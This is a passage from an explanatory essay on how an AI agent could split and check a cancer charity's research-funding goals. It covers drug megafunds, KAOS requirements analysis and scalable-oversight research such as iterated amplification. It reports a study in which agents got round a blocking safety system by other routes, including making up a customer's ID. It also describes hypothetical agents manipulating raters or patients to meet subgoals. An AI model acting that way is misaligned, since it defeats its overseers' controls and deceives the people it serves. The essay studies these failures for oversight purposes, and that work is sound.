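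The main objection is that cancer drugs may fail together. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledged that many cancers share biochemical pathways, and assumed a 20% correlation between the values of any two drugs. Lo later calculated how much the chance of at least three successes in 150 programmes depends on the correlation between their outcomes:

| Correlation between any two programmes | Chance of at least three successes |
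|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 80% | 23% |

The mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008 had a similar weakness, because lenders underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. A fund could reduce the risk by investing in drugs that work through different biological mechanisms. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2012), by the same three authors, argues that a megafund would have a reason to do this, since another drug that cuts off a tumour's blood supply adds little protection if the fund already owns several.

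According to Cho and colleagues, nobody has launched a pure megafund, but some companies use parts of the idea. One is BridgeBio, which Lo co-founded to develop drugs for rare diseases. Lo argues that a rare-disease portfolio can be much smaller than a megafund, with 10 to 20 programmes and $400–500 million, because these drugs succeed more often and a failure in one disease is little evidence about another. Failures may be more closely linked among rare cancers that share a mutation, although cancers with the same mutation responded differently in the vemurafenib trial.

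A charity with a few million pounds can't build even the smaller kind of portfolio, but it could pay for several cheap early studies or join other funders. *Funding global health product R&D* describes the Portfolio-to-Impact model, which estimates how much a set of programmes for neglected diseases would cost and how many products it would produce. The model uses averages for each type of product, such as new vaccines or repurposed drugs, so the charity could use it to plan a joint portfolio but not to judge a particular drug.

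### How rare cancers end up with nothing

Diversification doesn't ensure that every group of patients gets help. Suppose the charity has £4 million and six possible projects, each of which costs £1 million. The agent has already allowed for the chance of failure in these invented figures:

| Project | Type of cancer | Expected patients helped |
|---|---|---|
| A | Common | 300 |
| B | Common | 240 |
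| C | Common | 180 |
| D | Common | 120 |
| E | Rare | 40 |
| F | Rare | 30 |

If the agent maximises the expected number of patients helped, it will fund A, B, C and D, and rare cancers will get nothing. The trustees can change this by giving patients with rare cancers more weight or by reserving a share of the budget for them:

| Rule | Projects funded | Common-cancer patients | Rare-cancer patients | Total |
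|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the most patients | A, B, C, D | 840 | 0 | 840 |
| Count each rare-cancer patient as two | A, B, C, D | 840 | 0 | 840 |
| Count each rare-cancer patient as five | A, B, C, E | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Reserve a quarter of the budget for rare cancers | A, B, C, E | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Reserve half of the budget for rare cancers | A, B, E, F | 540 | 70 | 610 |

If the trustees set explicit weights, they have to say how much more they care about one group, and the agent can apply the same weight to every project. But people find it hard to choose a number, and a weight that sounds generous may not change the plan, as happens here when each rare-cancer patient counts as two.

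A minimum share is easier to understand and guarantees rare cancers some money, though it might pay for poor projects if there aren't enough good ones. It also implicitly gives more weight to helping a person with a rare cancer than a person with a common one. Replacing D with E would help 120 fewer people with common cancers and 40 more with rare ones, a ratio of three to one. Replacing C with F would help 180 fewer and 30 more, a ratio of six to one. The agent should show the trustees these ratios before they choose a share.

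Cho and colleagues use both methods in their proposed fund, which would cover eight areas of medicine and four stages of development. Investors choose weights for financial return, risk and health benefit, and each of the 32 combinations must get between about 1% and 5% of the money. They measure health benefit in *disability-adjusted life years*, the years that people lose to illness, disability and early death. Here are three of their simulated portfolios:

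| Portfolio | Patients with the targeted diseases | Life years lost to those diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 44.0 million | 243.9 million |
| Lowest financial risk | 48.6 million | 241.7 million |
| Greatest health benefit | 40.8 million | 325.3 million |

The portfolio with the greatest health benefit reaches the fewest patients, because it is weighted towards diseases that do more harm to each person. So "help the most" has at least two meanings. These figures overstate what the drugs would achieve, since a drug usually treats only some of the people with diseases in its area.

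*Staged funding* is a third approach, in which the agent starts several projects with small amounts and gives more to those that do well. Suppose project E's expected 40 patients come from a 25% chance of helping 160 people and a 75% chance of helping nobody, and a £50,000 pilot study could show which. If the pilot succeeds, the agent should fund E instead of D, because E would help 160 people and D 120. Otherwise, it should fund D.

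The average is then 0.25 × 160 + 0.75 × 120 = 130 patients, ten more than from D alone. The £50,000 would have helped about six people if the agent had spent it on D, so the pilot is worth running even with no extra weight on rare cancers. But the agent has to set fair gates, because a rare-cancer project may need two years to find enough patients for a pilot, and would lose to every common-cancer project if the charity judged them all after six months.

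The agent should also count only the patients who wouldn't get help without the charity. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody else would fund each common-cancer project, but only a 10% chance for each rare one. Project A then adds 30 patients, B adds 24, E adds 36 and F adds 27, while C and D add only 18 and 12. The agent would choose A, B, E and F. Reserving half of the budget leads to the same plan, but here no patient is given extra weight. These probabilities are hard to estimate, but ignoring them assumes that nobody else would fund any of the projects.

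The charity could sensibly combine the three approaches by reserving a small share for pilots in rare cancers, then using explicit weights to decide which projects get full funding. The trustees would still have to choose the share and the weights.

### Choosing diseases that don't pay

Anthropic made a choice of this kind in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reports that the company will look for treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and will concentrate on the preclinical stage. A company that ranked programmes by expected profit would put these diseases last, so Anthropic's choice of a different objective changed the ranking before any model had looked for a drug.

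The Decoder also reports that, according to Anthropic, its Claude model analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and picked out 32 candidates for computer screening. This is a very quick first filter, but it provides little evidence of how many patients will benefit, because most drugs fail in the later stages, where most of the money is also spent.

"Diseases that drug companies neglect" still covers different problems. Some diseases are unprofitable because few people have them, and others because the people who have them are poor. The rare diseases may need very small trials and the others very cheap drugs, so Anthropic also has to decide how to divide its effort between the two groups.

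The company's second reason for the programmes is that first-hand experience will help it build better AI tools for the industry. The two aims could conflict, because a disease with plenty of data might teach the company more about its models, while patients with a disease that has hardly any data might be in greater need. A charity using Anthropic's list as a guide would need to know which aim decided each choice.

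### Where the comparison breaks down

In a drug portfolio, one success can often pay for many failures, but an agent's subgoals may all be necessary. Suppose a trial needs both a drug supply, which has a 90% chance of working out, and enough patients, which has a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 27%. Improving the supply's chance by ten percentage points would raise this to 30%, while the same improvement in finding patients would raise it to 36%. So when every step is necessary, the agent should usually put extra effort into the weakest one, whereas a portfolio manager might drop the weakest programme.

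Drug companies can also estimate the chance of success from thousands of earlier programmes, but an agent's subgoal, such as persuading five hospitals to share their records, may have no such history. A formula can look just as precise when its probability is a guess, so the agent should give a range for the probability and show whether the ranking of subgoals changes within it. It should also avoid moving money towards subgoals just because they are easy to measure. Contract-first decomposition creates this risk when an agent chooses its plans.

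The biggest difference is in what counts as success. A company can add up profits from lung cancer and a rare sarcoma because both are in pounds or dollars, but profit can be a poor guide to how many treatments reach patients. Cho and colleagues tested this by changing the market value of approved drugs in their simulated fund:

| Market value of approved drugs | Return to shareholders per year | Drugs approved |
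|---|---|---|
| Half the usual value | 9.0% | 33.2 |
| Usual value | 12.0% | 24.7 |
| Twice the usual value | 12.0% | 14.7 |

When drugs are worth less, the fund can buy more programmes for the same money, so it produces more treatments and less profit. An investor would prefer the second row, while a charity that wants new treatments would prefer the first. The agent can use the same formulas for both, but for the charity it has to replace profit with a measure of benefit that the trustees have agreed to.

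## Checking a decomposition before work starts

Before the agent spends the money it has divided among the subgoals, it should check that meeting all of them would achieve the charity's goal. Requirements engineers have a method for this called KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"). Its standard examples come from train and aircraft control, where a gap in a plan can kill people.

### The satisfaction argument

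The core of the method is the satisfaction argument, which van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, calls an important but often neglected part of a requirements engineer's job. It has this form:

R, E, D ⊢ G

R stands for the *requirements*, the subgoals that the system is responsible for. E stands for the *expectations*, the subgoals that other people or devices are responsible for and that the system can't enforce. D stands for the *domain properties*, facts about the world. The symbol ⊢ means that the goal, G, follows from R, E and D together.

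Suppose the goal is to keep a train's doors closed while it is moving. The doors will stay closed if the controller keeps them closed whenever the measured speed isn't zero (R), the sensor measures the speed correctly (E), and a moving train's speed is never zero (D). If the sensor sticks at zero, the doors may open while the train is moving, even though the controller is working correctly.

Now suppose the trustees have agreed on this goal: "Within five years, adults whose bone tumour has come back after surgery can get an approved drug that helps them." They have also set two limits. The charity must publish the results of all the research it funds, and nobody outside the trial may find out who the patients are. The agent proposes five subgoals:

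| Subgoal | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Get approval for a trial of the old heart drug | The agent and an ethics committee |
| Once the trial has approval, treat 20 patients and show that tumours shrink in at least six | A hospital |
| Get the drug approved for this tumour | The agent and the regulator |
| Build a database of research on all rare cancers | The agent |
| Publish each patient's age, hospital and scan results | The agent |

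The agent controls only part of this plan. It can write a good application, but it can only expect that the regulator will approve it. Listing requirements and expectations separately shows the trustees how much depends on other people.

Since the drug may also fail, the agent can argue only that patients will get a treatment if the drug works. The agent could also offer the trustees a weaker goal that it is more likely to be able to guarantee: within two years, the charity will know whether the drug shrinks these tumours, and will still have most of its money if it doesn't.

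### Completeness, consistency and minimality

Van Lamsweerde gives three conditions for splitting a goal G correctly into subgoals G<sub>1</sub> to G<sub>n</sub>, given the known domain properties, Dom:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | {G<sub>1</sub>, …, G<sub>n</sub>, Dom} ⊨ G | If the subgoals and the facts all hold, so does the goal |
| Consistency | {G<sub>1</sub>, …, G<sub>n</sub>, Dom} ⊭ false | The subgoals and the facts can all hold together |
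| Minimality | {every G<sub>j</sub> except G<sub>i</sub>, Dom} ⊭ G, for each i | Without any one subgoal, the goal no longer follows |

The downward refinement property is no substitute for these conditions, since it concerns only whether the agent can work out an outline in detail.

To test completeness, the agent can imagine that it has achieved every subgoal and look for a way the goal could still fail. Suppose the trial succeeds and the regulator approves the drug, but the manufacturer has stopped making it because heart patients now take something newer. Patients still can't get it, so the agent has to add the subgoal of securing a supply of the drug.

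Consistency matters partly because anything follows from a contradiction. If two subgoals can't both hold, the split passes the completeness test automatically, so the proof that the subgoals together achieve the broad goal is worthless.

The database fails the minimality test because patients could get the drug without it and it serves none of the other goals. The agent should remove it or ask the trustees whether they want it for another reason. Patients could also get the drug if the results weren't published, but publishing them serves the charity's rule on openness. That makes publishing *pertinent*, Van Lamsweerde's term for a requirement that is used in the argument for at least one of the goals.

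An agent shouldn't use minimality as a reason to remove backups. A second candidate drug can look unnecessary, so the agent should record the two drugs as an OR-split, meaning that only one of them has to work.

Different kinds of split need different checks. Tueno Fotso, Frappier and colleagues (2018), in *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications*, list what an engineer has to prove for each. These are the main conditions for two subgoals:

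| Split | What must be true | Example from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Achieving both subgoals achieves the parent | A supply of the drug and a regulator's approval together let patients get it |
| OR | Achieving either subgoal achieves the parent, and the other can then no longer start | Once the manufacturer delivers the drug, nobody can order it again from a contract laboratory |
| Milestone | The last step achieves the parent, and finishing the first always makes the last possible eventually | After the trial, the hospital has the records that the regulator requires |

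The OR condition keeps the charity from paying twice. The milestone condition catches a trial that succeeds but produces evidence the regulator won't accept.

### Asking why and how

Engineers build a tree of goals by asking how each goal can be met, which gives its subgoals, and why it matters, which gives the purpose behind it. They stop asking how when one person, organisation or program can take responsibility for a subgoal, and why when the answer is beyond the reach of everyone in the plan, such as "so that fewer people die of cancer".

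Asking why a subgoal is needed can also reveal a missing subgoal at the same level. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* gives an example from a plan for San Francisco's BART trains, which stated that a train must never enter a closed gate. The rule is meant to keep trains off a switch in the wrong position. This also requires the gate to be closed whenever the switch is in that position, which is a separate subgoal.

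If the charity's agent asks why it should treat 20 patients, the answer is to convince the regulator that the drug helps. The agent should therefore find out before the trial what kind of evidence the regulator accepts, because the regulator may want a comparison group or a longer follow-up.

Engineers can also find gaps by comparing a split with a pattern that somebody has already proved correct. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, introduced such patterns to KAOS. One of them splits the goal "whenever C holds, T eventually follows" into three subgoals. Here, ◇ means "eventually" and W means "unless":

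| Subgoal | Train | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| C ⇒ ◇D | The signal ahead of a waiting train eventually changes to "go" | The ethics committee eventually approves the trial |
| C ∧ D ⇒ ◇T | Once the signal is "go", the train moves to the next stretch of track | Once the trial has approval, the hospital treats eligible patients |
| C ⇒ C W T | The train stays where it is until it moves to the next stretch | Patients stay eligible until the hospital treats them |

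The last row is easy to forget. When an engineer left it out of the train example, a program found a counterexample in which the train moved backwards. The program checks only sequences of events up to a set length, so it can show that a split is wrong but not that it is right.

The agent's plan for the trial has the same gap. While the ethics committee is deciding, some patients may start chemotherapy elsewhere, and the trial may not accept patients who have had it recently. The hospital could then have permission to treat 20 patients but none who are eligible.

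### Looking for obstacles

A valid argument can still rest on a false assumption. Engineers use *obstacle analysis* to find such assumptions by looking for ways the plan could fail. An *obstacle* is a condition that would prevent a goal from being met, is compatible with the known facts, and could really happen. For each subgoal at the bottom of the tree, they list as many obstacles as they can, judge how likely and serious each one is, and change the plan to deal with the important ones.

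Van Lamsweerde shows how checking a decomposition could have revealed the cause of an aircraft accident in Warsaw. The goal was to enable reverse thrust, which slows a plane down, whenever the plane was moving on the runway. The software couldn't detect this directly, so it checked whether the wheels were turning. The designers had assumed that a plane's wheels turn whenever it is moving on the runway.

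To look for obstacles, an engineer negates the assumption that a moving plane's wheels are turning, and supposes that the plane is moving but they aren't. The engineer then lists what the wheels need in order to turn. They have to be out and unbroken, and the plane mustn't be aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). Known facts about runways don't rule out aquaplaning, and it happened in Warsaw.

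The charity's agent similarly assumes that patients benefit if their tumours shrink. It measures shrinkage because it can't directly observe whether the drug helps. Patients could be no better off, though, if the shrinkage doesn't last or the side effects are unbearable. If most tumours grow back within four months, the trial could meet its target of six responses out of 20 without helping anyone for long. The agent should therefore follow patients for at least a year and record their survival and symptoms.

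There are several ways to deal with an obstacle. These are van Lamsweerde's main tactics, applied to the risk that the manufacturer stops making the heart drug:

| Tactic | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Substitute another goal | Test a similar drug that several companies make |
| Change who is responsible | Pay a contract laboratory to make the drug |
| Weaken the goal | Promise the drug only to patients who took part in the trial |
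| Restore the goal after a failure | Watch stocks and find a new supplier if they run low |
| Prevent the obstacle | Sign a five-year supply agreement |
| Reduce the harm | Store enough of the drug for current patients to finish treatment |

Weakening the goal changes what the charity will achieve, so the trustees should decide whether to do it. The agent can choose among the other options within its budget.

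Obstacle analysis depends on people thinking of the right facts. *Runtime Fault Detection in Programmed Molecular Systems* (2017) describes a project that used KAOS to design a molecular device. Most of the obstacles were subtle, and the designers found them by hand while trying to prove that the subgoals satisfied their parent goal. So the agent should try to write out in full the argument that its subgoals satisfy the parent goal, even if it never completes a formal proof.

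Describing obstacles precisely also helps people find better fixes. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the method to software that detects pedestrians. An engineer who knows only that the software "missed a pedestrian" can't tell what to change. Bad weather and a pedestrian too small to detect are separate obstacles, and adding more children to the training data addresses only the second. Similarly, "the trial failed" could mean that the drug doesn't work, that the dose was too low or that patients stopped taking it.

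### Conflicts that appear only sometimes

Subgoals can be compatible in general but conflict in particular circumstances. Van Lamsweerde calls such goals *divergent* and the circumstances a *boundary condition*. In one example, a scientific journal promises to keep its reviewers anonymous and to send their reports to authors unaltered. The promises conflict if a reviewer is well known as the only French expert on the subject and makes typically French mistakes in English.

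The charity's duties to publish results and to protect patients' identities conflict in the same way. If only one 23-year-old in the country has had this tumour, publishing each patient's age and hospital identifies that person, even without a name. This is especially likely with a rare cancer. The agent could publish combined results and let researchers see individual records only if they agree to keep them confidential.

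Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a similar compromise in *QUARE*, a system in which five AI agents argue for different qualities in a software design. In their example of a self-driving car, the safety agent allowed up to 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data so that the car could check for faults, while the efficiency agent required it to take no more than 30 milliseconds. They agreed on a fast process for at least 99% of cases and a slower, more thorough one for anomalies.

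When there is no such compromise, someone has to decide which goal to relax. The BART plan limited how far a train's commanded speed could exceed its actual speed, to keep trains a safe distance apart. It also required the commanded speed to be at least 7 mph above the actual speed, for passenger comfort. Near an obstacle, no commanded speed could satisfy both rules. Van Lamsweerde keeps the safety rule and relaxes the comfort rule.

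### Limits on every part and on the whole

Safety and ethical limits have to apply to every subgoal, because a subagent may find a harmful way to achieve a harmless-sounding one. The subgoal "Patients stay eligible until the hospital treats them" fills the gap in the trial plan, but a subagent could achieve it by persuading patients to put off chemotherapy. If the charity's limits include "no patient delays standard treatment for the trial", the subagent has to find another way, such as recruiting patients only after the ethics committee has approved the trial, or asking doctors whether the trial could safely accept people who have had chemotherapy.

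*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to enforce this. The principal, or a policy service the principal trusts, first approves a structured contract that covers required results, forbidden results and spending. Before starting a new subgoal, the agent must supply evidence, which a program can check, that the subgoal is no broader than what the principal has authorised. The agent's own explanation doesn't count as evidence.

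The agent can copy some limits, such as a ban on animal experiments, to every part, but this doesn't work for limits on a total or a combination. If it copies a £100,000 spending limit to six subagents, they can together spend more than £400,000 without any of them exceeding it. If one subagent publishes patients' ages, another their hospitals and a third their treatment dates, a neighbour could combine the three to identify someone. So the agent also has to check the combined result.

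Some evidence suggests that checking only individual actions isn't enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handled customer transactions. A safety system blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, the agents often tried another, for example by making up a customer's identification number. This was a single experiment with two fairly small models, so the percentages may not apply to stronger agents.

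### Goals with no clear test

Some goals, such as "make the trial bearable for patients", have no point at which everyone would agree that the agent has achieved them. KAOS calls these *soft goals*. A subgoal contributes to a soft goal or works against it. For example, home visits would make the trial more bearable, while weekly hospital scans would make it less so. The aim is to *satisfice* the soft goal, which means to achieve it within acceptable limits.

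Van Lamsweerde describes a procedure for passing such judgements up the tree. Each goal gets one of four main labels: satisficed, denied, conflicting (there is reason to label it both satisficed and denied) or undetermined. If the plan includes both home visits and weekly scans, "bearable for patients" might be labelled conflicting. The procedure can't determine how many scans are too many, but it shows the agent where it needs someone's judgement, in this case the patients'.

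For a soft goal, the agent can check that it has recorded the harmful effects of each subgoal as well as the helpful ones, that every hard limit still holds, and that the trustees have agreed on a rough measure, such as the share of patients who drop out. But it can't prove that low dropout means patients find the trial bearable, since they may stay because they have no other hope.

Probabilities may help if the difficulty is uncertainty rather than a vague goal. *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (2020) estimates how likely each obstacle is and passes the probabilities up the tree to the main goal. Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance of losing its drug supply, a 20% chance of finding too few patients and a 40% chance that tumours soon grow back. If these are independent and any one of them would defeat the goal, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.8 ×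 0.6, or about 43%. Removing the supply risk would raise this to 48%, while halving the risk of regrowth, perhaps by adding a second drug, would raise it to about 58%. The estimates are guesses, but the trustees can see which one matters most and ask a specialist about it.

An agent could also ask a language model to grade the split. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) uses a model to score from 1 to 5 how well a set of subgoals covers a task, and to check whether the subgoals together advance their parent goal and whether they overlap. But those subgoals describe work already done on a computer, so the model can compare them with a recording. The charity's programme has no recording because it hasn't happened yet, and Oota and colleagues found that a model's scores for plans barely correlated with success.

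### Letting software check the plan

Language models can put simple tasks into the form KAOS needs. In *Language models are robotic planners*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024) asked two versions of GPT-4 to write goal trees for 20 household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. One version's steps exactly matched a human-written program in 14 tasks, and the other's did in 15.

A farm robot built by Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, goes further and checks the plan against a separate account of what the farmer wanted. A farmer might ask it to drive to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature, then take a carbon dioxide reading if it is below 30°C and a thermal picture if it isn't. The system then works as follows:

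1. One language model writes the mission as a series of robot actions.
2. Another model, which can't see the mission, writes a specification in *temporal logic*, a formal language for what must happen and in what order.
3. A program generates examples of behaviour that the specification allows.
4. A model from a different company judges whether those examples match the farmer's request. If they don't, the specification goes back for rewriting.
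5. A *model checker*, a program that searches every possible run of the mission, tests whether any run breaks the specification. If one does, the mission goes back for rewriting.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each. These are the totals for each type of request:

| Type of request | Successful attempts | Conflicts found | Conflicts the system resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as "below 30°C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
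| Implicit, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The system did better on precise requests. The farmers' missions were all simple sequences with no "if" conditions, and the researchers had chosen them from about 50 candidates because these missions suited the robot. The charity's mandate is much closer to the implicit requests.

One of the successful missions was to plant 300 feet of long beans. Zuzuárregui and Carpin report that a farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of only about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the specification did not require the robot to stay inside the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such a system also needs constraints that apply to every mission.

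Dantas and colleagues found that current systems that check plans thoroughly can handle only 5 to 30 actions, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the plan's length. One program checked workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, but only if the whole workflow was fixed in advance. It was still useful, finding that 27% of 18 workflows had structural faults and 55% broke a rule about human approval.

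The charity could use a program like that to check its trial plan, for example to confirm that nobody treats a patient before the ethics committee approves the trial. It couldn't check the search for new drugs in the same way, because that work is less predictable.

Translating the rules into formal language is often a bigger problem than checking them. On one test that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's descriptions of planning problems were valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But a verifier can't detect a mistranslated rule, so it may approve a dangerous plan. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for most of the field's main claims, including this one, as "Very Low".

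### A proof about the wrong goal

The main objection to these checks is that they compare the subgoals with the written goal, not with what the principal meant. Suppose the trustees wrote "an approved drug that helps them" and the agent defined "helps" as shrinking tumours. The agent could then prove that its split is complete, consistent and minimal, and still give patients nothing they value. A formal proof could make matters worse by convincing the trustees that they don't need to read the plan.

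The agent could describe the split to the trustees in plain language and ask whether it is what they want. They might well approve a bad plan, though. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks, some participants did not notice that the agent's chosen itinerary conflicted with the task, even when they were involved in carrying out the plan. Explanations may help. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that they helped people judge plans more accurately but hardly changed how much people trusted the planner.

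The trustees would probably notice more if the agent described the plan's consequences as well as its steps. "We will run a 20-patient trial" sounds reasonable to almost anyone, but a trustee could object if the agent also wrote, "Children with this tumour will get nothing from this programme."

Concrete scenarios make this more systematic. KAOS uses positive scenarios, which show what people want, and negative ones, which show what they don't. Van Lamsweerde describes a program that generates new scenarios and asks the user to accept or reject them. For example, the program asks whether the controller may open the doors when a train has started and a passenger presses the alarm. The user should say no, because the train is moving, and the program then excludes that behaviour.

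The charity's agent should look for scenarios in which the plan succeeds on paper but the trustees might be disappointed:

| Suppose that in five years… | If the trustees would be disappointed, the agent should… |
|---|---|
| The drug shrinks tumours, but patients live no longer | Make survival or quality of life the main measure |
| The regulator has approved the drug, but hospitals can't afford it | Add a subgoal about price |
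| The drug works, but only two hospitals offer it | Add a subgoal about access |
| The drug fails, but doctors now know which mutation drives the tumour | Keep the plan, but not count this as success |

These questions are easy to answer, and a trustee disappointed by an outcome can usually explain why, which may reveal a goal nobody wrote down. But no list of scenarios covers everything, and van Lamsweerde found that complicated systems could produce a large number of questions. The agent should start with outcomes that are fairly likely and would change how it spends the money.

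The agent could also ask someone else to split the goal independently and compare the results. If only one split includes a subgoal about price, the trustees can decide whether it belongs. The farm robot works partly this way. One request was for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading of each tree, two of each, or two taken between them. The arbiter rejected the specification's interpretation, and the model wrote a better one. But no one asked the farmer, so the models could have agreed on the wrong meaning.

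Agreement is strong evidence only if the splits are independent. Suppose each of two planners has a 20% chance of overlooking a necessary subgoal. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it 4% of the time. But if the wording of the mandate leads both to overlook it in 10% of cases, and their other mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it about 11% of the time, even though each planner's overall chance of overlooking it is still 20%.

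Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that even small amounts of shared information biased their models, so they let the models compare only the number of tasks in the mission. The charity can get more independence by choosing a different kind of planner, because another language model would start from the same sentence and may have learned from much of the same text. A nurse who treats people with this tumour, or a patient who has had it, is more likely to think of something that the agent and the trustees have both missed.

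## Letting people judge the parts when they cannot judge the whole

A plan that passes every check before work starts can still lead to bad work, so somebody has to judge the results as they come in. If the charity's agent reads 4,000 papers and recommends spending most of the budget on the old heart drug, no trustee can repeat the reading, and it could take years to see whether patients live longer. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people judge AI work too long or difficult to judge unaided. Many of these methods split the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

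### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about training models on tasks that nobody can demonstrate or score. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transport system, where people's quick judgements may be poor and the real results take ten years to appear. Developers could train the model on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but the model might then learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

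Their method, *iterated amplification*, has a person work with copies of the model:

1. The person takes a hard question and asks a simpler subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The person repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly.
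5. The person starts again with the improved model, whose better answers make harder questions manageable.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If all goes well, the final model does roughly what an enormous team of people could do together. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and produces the training examples.

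In the transport example, the person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much risk the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hope the model would learn these values from how the person combines the answers.

They tested the method on five toy problems, with a hard-coded program in place of the person. One problem is like asking where a card ends up if someone shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way 40 times. The program asks where the card is after 20 shuffles, and then where a card starting there ends up after 20 more. It can keep halving the number until it reaches a single shuffle, which it can look up.

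The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the problem. Examples of how to split a problem can therefore replace a much larger number of correct answers. But every problem had a known, exact split, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

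### Recursive reward modelling and the book summaries

Another method splits the judging instead of the question. A *reward model* learns from people's feedback to predict how much they will like a result, and an agent then learns to produce results that score well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained this way on easier tasks help people judge the next agent. For example, if an agent is learning to write fantasy novels, other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so nobody has to read every draft in full.

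The assistants have to judge every aspect that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody judges. If the charity's assistants check a trial plan's cost, schedule and statistics but not the burden on patients, the agent could learn to save money by making patients travel to hospital every week. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one agent propose how to divide the judging and another look for omissions. It leaves open whether small mistakes by the assistants would lead to larger ones in the agents they help to train.

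OpenAI tried a related approach on real work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early language model, to summarise novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book.

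People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text the model was given, usually a passage or a set of earlier summaries. Having people read whole books would have made each training example over 50 times more expensive.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. Summaries written by people were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and those of whole books scored lower than its work on any single step because errors built up. For example, if each of three rounds keeps 90% of the important points, the final summary keeps only about 73% of them, even though a person would probably approve each round.

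Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it, but a person who hasn't read the novel still can't easily judge the summary. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from later research on helping people judge AI. A model that criticised other models' work made individual reviewers better, but a reviewer working with the model did no better than the model alone. Debate between AI systems helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

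### Can hard judgements be built from easy ones?

Both methods assume that people can reach a hard judgement by combining easy ones. *Factored cognition* is the idea that thinking can be split into small pieces, which different workers do without seeing the whole. Wu and colleagues, citing work by the research group Ought, say it is an open question how many real tasks people can split this way.

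Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If a person with ten copies of the model does even slightly better than one copy alone, the model has something to learn from. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model, which have no office politics or conflicting preferences, should be easier to coordinate than employees.

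One objection is that a part may be misleading without its context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but Wu and colleagues' model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A subagent working for the charity could read that "patients tolerated the drug well" and not know that the chapter covers only patients who finished the trial. Wu and colleagues gave their model summaries of earlier passages, which helped, but the more context a part includes, the longer a person takes to judge it.

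Another objection is that some conclusions depend on details that look unimportant in every part. Resentment between two characters may build through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The charity's subagents could similarly miss a link between diseases, such as Greka's cargo receptor.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to split a task, though they doubt this would solve the problem of scattered details. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model doesn't have to split a problem when it answers, so it may learn to consider the problem as a whole. This helps with efficiency more than oversight, because if the person's combined answers missed a link between scattered details, the model would learn from those incomplete answers.

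People could instead judge criticisms of the whole answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with school mathematics questions that most participants found hard. Participants answered 44% correctly alone, 69% when they could compare two answers from an AI model, and 70% when they could also read two of the model's critiques. That was slightly better than the model, whose own answers were right 63% of the time, but adding another layer of critiques lowered the participants' score to 66%.

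### Errors that nobody can find

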